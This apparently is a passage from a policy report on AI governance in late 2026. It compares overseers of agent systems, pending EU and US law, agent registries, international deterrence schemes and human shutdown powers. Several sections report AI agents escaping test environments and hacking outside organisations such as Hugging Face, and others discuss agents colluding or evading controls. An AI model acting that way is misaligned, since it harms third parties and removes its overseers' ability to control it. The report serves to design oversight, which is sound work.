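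| Independent evaluators | Whatever developers or the law allow | High, but few people | Days or weeks | Depends on who pays them | High if a regulator licenses them |
| National governments | Whatever the law compels | Uneven | Slow, except for emergency orders | Free of companies in principle, but with interests of their own | Through elections and courts, in democracies |
| International bodies | Whatever states grant | They would have to build it | Slowest | Free of any one state, at best | Low, because many states must agree |
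| The public, through representatives | Only through others | Low on technical matters | Slow | High | High if terms are short |

Developers can read everything their own agents write and shut them down immediately. OpenAI could do both in July 2026, but its staff did not understand the warnings. Developers also lack independence, since reporting a serious fault may delay one of their products. In a letter to the US Senate that cites the summer's incidents, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argue that the government should set binding safety standards rather than let companies set their own.

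Companies also try to shape the rules that bind them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a confidential draft that Anthropic offered to lawmakers. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

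Anthropic calls these sensible policies. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face could well fall below the bill's limits. Anthropic may sincerely believe the limits are right, but a company that drafts the limits on its own overseer has an obvious opportunity for regulatory capture.

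Platform operators can sometimes act sooner than developers, as Hugging Face did when it shut out the attacking agents a week before OpenAI traced them. This makes operators good first responders, but because they have power only over their own platforms, they are poorly suited to overseeing a system that spans many.

Independent evaluators have the right skills but usually see only what a developer shows them. For example, OpenAI chose the dates that METR could investigate. How evaluators are paid is another weakness. Anthropic's draft would let AI companies pay their evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results, but an evaluator that reported unfavorable results could still lose the next contract. Assigning evaluators to companies and paying them from a common fund would help here too.

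Supporters of private evaluators expect competition to keep them honest. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, in remarks published by Capitol Releases, calls for a competitive market of verifiers who answer for real-world outcomes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that there are only about five leading developers, so a government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently. Having so few buyers would also give each one a lot of power over verifiers, because a verifier that upset one would lose about a fifth of its possible customers.

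Governments can compel access. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* adds that the US government has classified intelligence, expertise in defending against weapons and secure computers that no company can replicate. But governments may still see little in practice. The Next Web reports that the EU's AI Office and its outside evaluators have struggled to get access to some leading models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that when an agent attacked another company, "we learned of it from a corporate blog."

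A government may also keep its rules secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a US licensing system that exists in practice, although by October the Trump administration had not published the framework behind it and outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Voters and courts can remove a bad official, but they cannot tell that an official has broken the rules unless they know what the rules are.

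The public has the strongest claim to decide what a coordinating system should protect, since it bears the harm if the system fails. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice in the November elections. But voting for a candidate is an imprecise way to express a view about one overseer. Representatives also have their own interests. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take over part of their work. In the vegetable market, the city could add a panel of shoppers and growers, chosen by lot for a year, with the power to summon the director for questioning and trigger a vote on her dismissal.

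None of the candidates does well on all five qualities, so it makes sense to divide the work among them. Developers and operators are best placed to pause an agent quickly. Evaluators can then examine the records, a public authority can decide on lasting penalties, and a court can hear appeals. Elected representatives should appoint the authority's leaders and be able to dismiss them. An international body would be slow to act, so it should handle only dangers that cross borders.

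### What the law covers in late 2026

#### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind most agents run on. It can demand information, evaluate a model and restrict its sale in the EU. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of yearly revenue, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

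The Commission's first big challenge concerns the agents that escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. In the Anthropic case, Claude attacked three outside organisations. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission's first requests to leading developers asked about outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Stanciuc reports that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

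An exemption may block the investigations. The Act does not apply to "research, testing and development" of systems and models that are not yet on the market (MLex, 2026), so some lawyers think both incidents are outside the Commission's authority. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter say the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The exemption makes sense for experiments that stay in the laboratory, but these agents harmed organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. In the Hugging Face case, about 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. If that model was already on the market in early July, OpenAI would find it harder to claim the exemption for those agents than for the rest, which ran on an unreleased model.

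Victims may also struggle to get compensation. The EU left a gap when it withdrew a planned directive on AI liability, and it is difficult to divide responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and use a system (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

The Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on each model's developer. The Commission could probably ask a developer how its agents behave as a group, by treating group behavior as a risk of the model. But if agents built on three companies' models form a cartel, no developer is responsible under the Act for the group as a whole. Competition law could still apply to the firms that used the agents.

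#### The United States

Congress has not passed a law on the most advanced AI, but members put forward three serious proposals in late 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
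|---|---|---|---|
| **Sponsors** | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| **Who tests models** | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| **Control over release** | The government can block a dangerous model | Developers need approval first | Models must meet government standards, and the government can block them |
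| **Distinctive feature** | No binding federal safety standards | A full licensing system | Liability for harm to third parties and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It is also the only one with a Republican sponsor. Its main weakness is that, although emergency powers would start almost immediately, most of the other measures would take 18 months. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems."

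Still, the three bills mainly regulate individual models and developers. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering groups of agents. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and it should not matter whether one agent or 700 took them. It would also have government evaluators test models before a company uses them internally, when thousands of copies might work together. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, which may not count as internal use.

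An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act would have required large developers to publish a plan covering their own use of models and their response to incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Such a plan could include rules for groups of agents. A separate bill, which Law360 describes in *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems that it considers capable of catastrophic harm. A "system" might include a group of agents, but the department would still need to know which agents belonged to the group and where they ran.

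Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. California already has a transparency law for the most advanced models, SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how California applies the law to matter for AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

California also sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A lawsuit like this can deal with a group of agents quite easily when one company ran them all, because the court does not have to decide which agent was at fault. But it comes after the harm, and it would be much harder to bring against a dozen companies whose agents caused damage only in combination.

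#### Singapore

The Singapore government's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, updated in May 2026, advises organisations to limit what each agent can do, to keep people accountable for the results, and to test agents together as well as individually. It therefore addresses groups of agents more directly than the European and American rules do. But the framework is voluntary, and an organisation can only test the agents it has access to, so the hotel chain could follow all the advice without learning how its purchasing agent would behave alongside the hospital's.

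### Tying every agent to a legal owner

Courts and regulators need somebody to hold responsible. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes legal frameworks that place basic constraints on AI agents in the spirit of existing law. Part of the proposal would tie every agent to a legal entity with humans behind it, such as a company. The sandbox economy has a similar rule, but only for agents that enter a market.

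Such a link would let an overseer refuse to deal with any agent that had no registered owner. The overseer could also fine an owner, who could not escape the fine by registering a new agent, or suspend all of an owner's agents together, including any created later. In the vegetable market, the overseer would see immediately that the hotel chain's two accounts belonged to the same company.

Searching for collusion would also become easier. A monitor could use the registry to group fifty agents by owner, then test pairs of owners instead of pairs of agents. If ten companies own the agents, it would have 45 pairs to test instead of 1,225. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it would flag fewer than one honest pair on average, down from about 12. It could also ignore agreements between agents with the same owner, which are usually legitimate.

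A grower could register its agents to a shell company with no money, so the law would have to require a deposit or insurance as well as registration. Registration works poorly against an agent that is already breaking the rules, because an agent that attacks a server has no reason to identify itself first. When many owners' agents empty the market together, the registry lists everyone involved but does not show how to divide the blame. OpenAI owned every agent that joined the attack on Hugging Face, so the missing link was between the attack and the company. Only identities that the agents could not remove would have provided that link.

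The registry could also be abused. Whoever ran it could see which companies used which agents, and could shut a critic out of much of the economy by cancelling one registration. The power to cancel registrations should therefore belong to somebody other than the registrar, preferably a court.

### An international body that its members can stop

A national registry does little about agents that run abroad, and no national government can easily restrain another country's most powerful AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that fear of sabotage already restrains countries to some degree. If one state tried to dominate the rest with AI, its rivals could disrupt the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and perhaps going as far as strikes on data centres. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

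Multi-sovereign deterrence, a design from 2026, adds a central body to this balance of threats. Member states would place most of the world's most advanced computing power in a few secure facilities run by an international organisation. The organisation would coordinate AI development there, track chips elsewhere and cut off access if anyone used the computers dangerously. Each member state would keep its own means of watching and stopping AI projects, including the organisation's. These would range from shared off-switches to, in extreme cases, intervention by a single state.

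The computers' location is meant to make secret violations harder, since these have undermined earlier treaties. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while running a secret weapons programme that employed about 40,000 people, and Western intelligence learned its true size only from defectors. A secret AI project might need far fewer people. Inspection would be easier if most of the advanced chips were in a handful of known places, where inspectors could see any large group of agents as a group.

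The states' own powers are meant to keep the organisation from becoming tyrannical. The main objection is that a state able to stop a corrupt organisation can also sabotage an honest one, which could start a war. If 20 states each have an independent 2% chance a year of stopping the organisation by mistake or for selfish reasons, the chance that at least one does so is 33% a year.

If a shared off-switch needed five of the 20 states to trigger it, such a stoppage would be very unlikely, and anyone who captured the organisation would have to win over 16 states to be safe from the switch. This looks much better than letting every state act alone. But the design keeps unilateral intervention as a last resort, and a frightened government may decide it is needed. If that government launched a missile strike on a shared data centre, it would be attacking every country that relied on the centre.

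A second weakness, which grows with time, is that the states' sabotage plans would have to keep working against any defences the organisation could develop with most of the world's advanced computing power. Supporters can fairly reply that countries will threaten each other's AI projects with or without an agreement, and that agreed warnings and off-switches are safer than improvised attacks. But their plan to press reluctant countries into joining, partly by announcing in advance what would provoke intervention, would create some of the danger it is meant to remove.

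### The November 2026 dispute

The overseers considered so far are all people or organisations. In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether AI itself should ever have the final say. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think people will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The article also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's Dario Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI.

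Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta and co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI both said that people should stay in charge. They warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control", though neither named Anthropic, according to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Hashim and colleagues note that Altman and Greg Brockman, also of OpenAI, have called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future".

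Amodei rejected the report, writing in a post that "it's absurd to suggest" he wants people to surrender their free will (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). He said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic added that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

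Axios stood by its report. A follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), says that Amodei accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei.

The company leaders all say publicly that people should stay in charge. Some of Anthropic's employees think people should sometimes hand over power, but Axios did not present this view as company policy. The leaders compete for customers and political support, so their statements are weak evidence of what their companies will do.

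Amodei's distinction is sensible but hard to apply to a coordinating system. Suspending one grower's agent for an hour looks like a task. But if an AI makes a million such decisions a day and nobody reads them, it is deciding who can do business in the city. The case for allowing this is that the AI may be faster and more consistent than officials, and perhaps less corrupt. Whether people can take the power back matters more than how large any one decision is. A city can try an AI judge for six months if it keeps human judges who can still do the work. Once those judges are gone, even a free and well-informed vote to end the trial might be impossible to carry out.

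### Who watches the overseer?

If every overseer needs another one above it, the chain never ends. Designers can instead have overseers watch each other, or give final oversight to a group of people too large and varied to corrupt all at once. In practice they would combine several protections, because each has a weakness.

With mutual checks, oversight runs in a circle. The competition office can investigate the market's director, a court can overrule the office, and the city council can change the law that the court applies. The danger is that these bodies find it more comfortable to protect each other than to check each other. If the head of the office, the judge and the director all owe their jobs to the same mayor, the checks exist only on paper. AIs that check each other may also fail, by colluding or by making the same errors.

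Published logs let outsiders help with oversight, but only if the logs are complete and somebody reads them. A grower could get a signed receipt for every decision about its agent and compare it with the public log, which would expose entries that the director had altered or left out. This comparison would not expose decisions she never recorded. Logs also show who buys what and at which price. Businesses want to keep that information private, and a cartel could use it to check on its members. A time delay or an independent auditor would reduce this problem, though the auditor would also need oversight.

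If an overseer's powers have an expiry date, its supporters have to win a renewal to keep it in place. Without one, the people who want to remove the overseer have to organise. Expiry dates work best when renewal is uncertain. A council that has renewed a director's emergency powers 20 times will probably do it again without much thought. An expiry date can also fall in the middle of a real attack, when the council must choose between renewing bad rules and having none.

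The right to leave lets members put pressure on an overseer even if they have no vote. It does little for a grower whose only customers are in the market. It can also defeat the purpose of the system, because a dangerous AI would be among the first to leave. One compromise is to let members move to a rival overseer that enforces the same ban on attacks. This would still give them some protection from a greedy or unfair overseer, but not from a bad rule that all the overseers shared.

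The last protection is a human power to shut the system down, which requires physical control that the system cannot override. This protection weakens as people come to depend on the system. Suppose the director's misconduct costs the city $50,000 a day, and closing the system while the city replaces her would cost $500,000 a day for ten days. Closing it would pay for itself only after 100 days, and on any given day it is cheaper to wait. If the growers and buyers can go back to trading by telephone at a cost of $100,000 a day, closing the system pays for itself in 20 days, and the threat to close it becomes believable.

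Whoever can shut the system down also gains power over everyone who relies on it, and could threaten a shutdown for private ends. Requiring several people from different institutions to act together reduces that danger but makes a shutdown slower. They would also need to practice. For example, a market could shut the system down for one ordinary trading day each year and trade by telephone instead. This would show whether the shutdown works and which members can no longer manage without the system.
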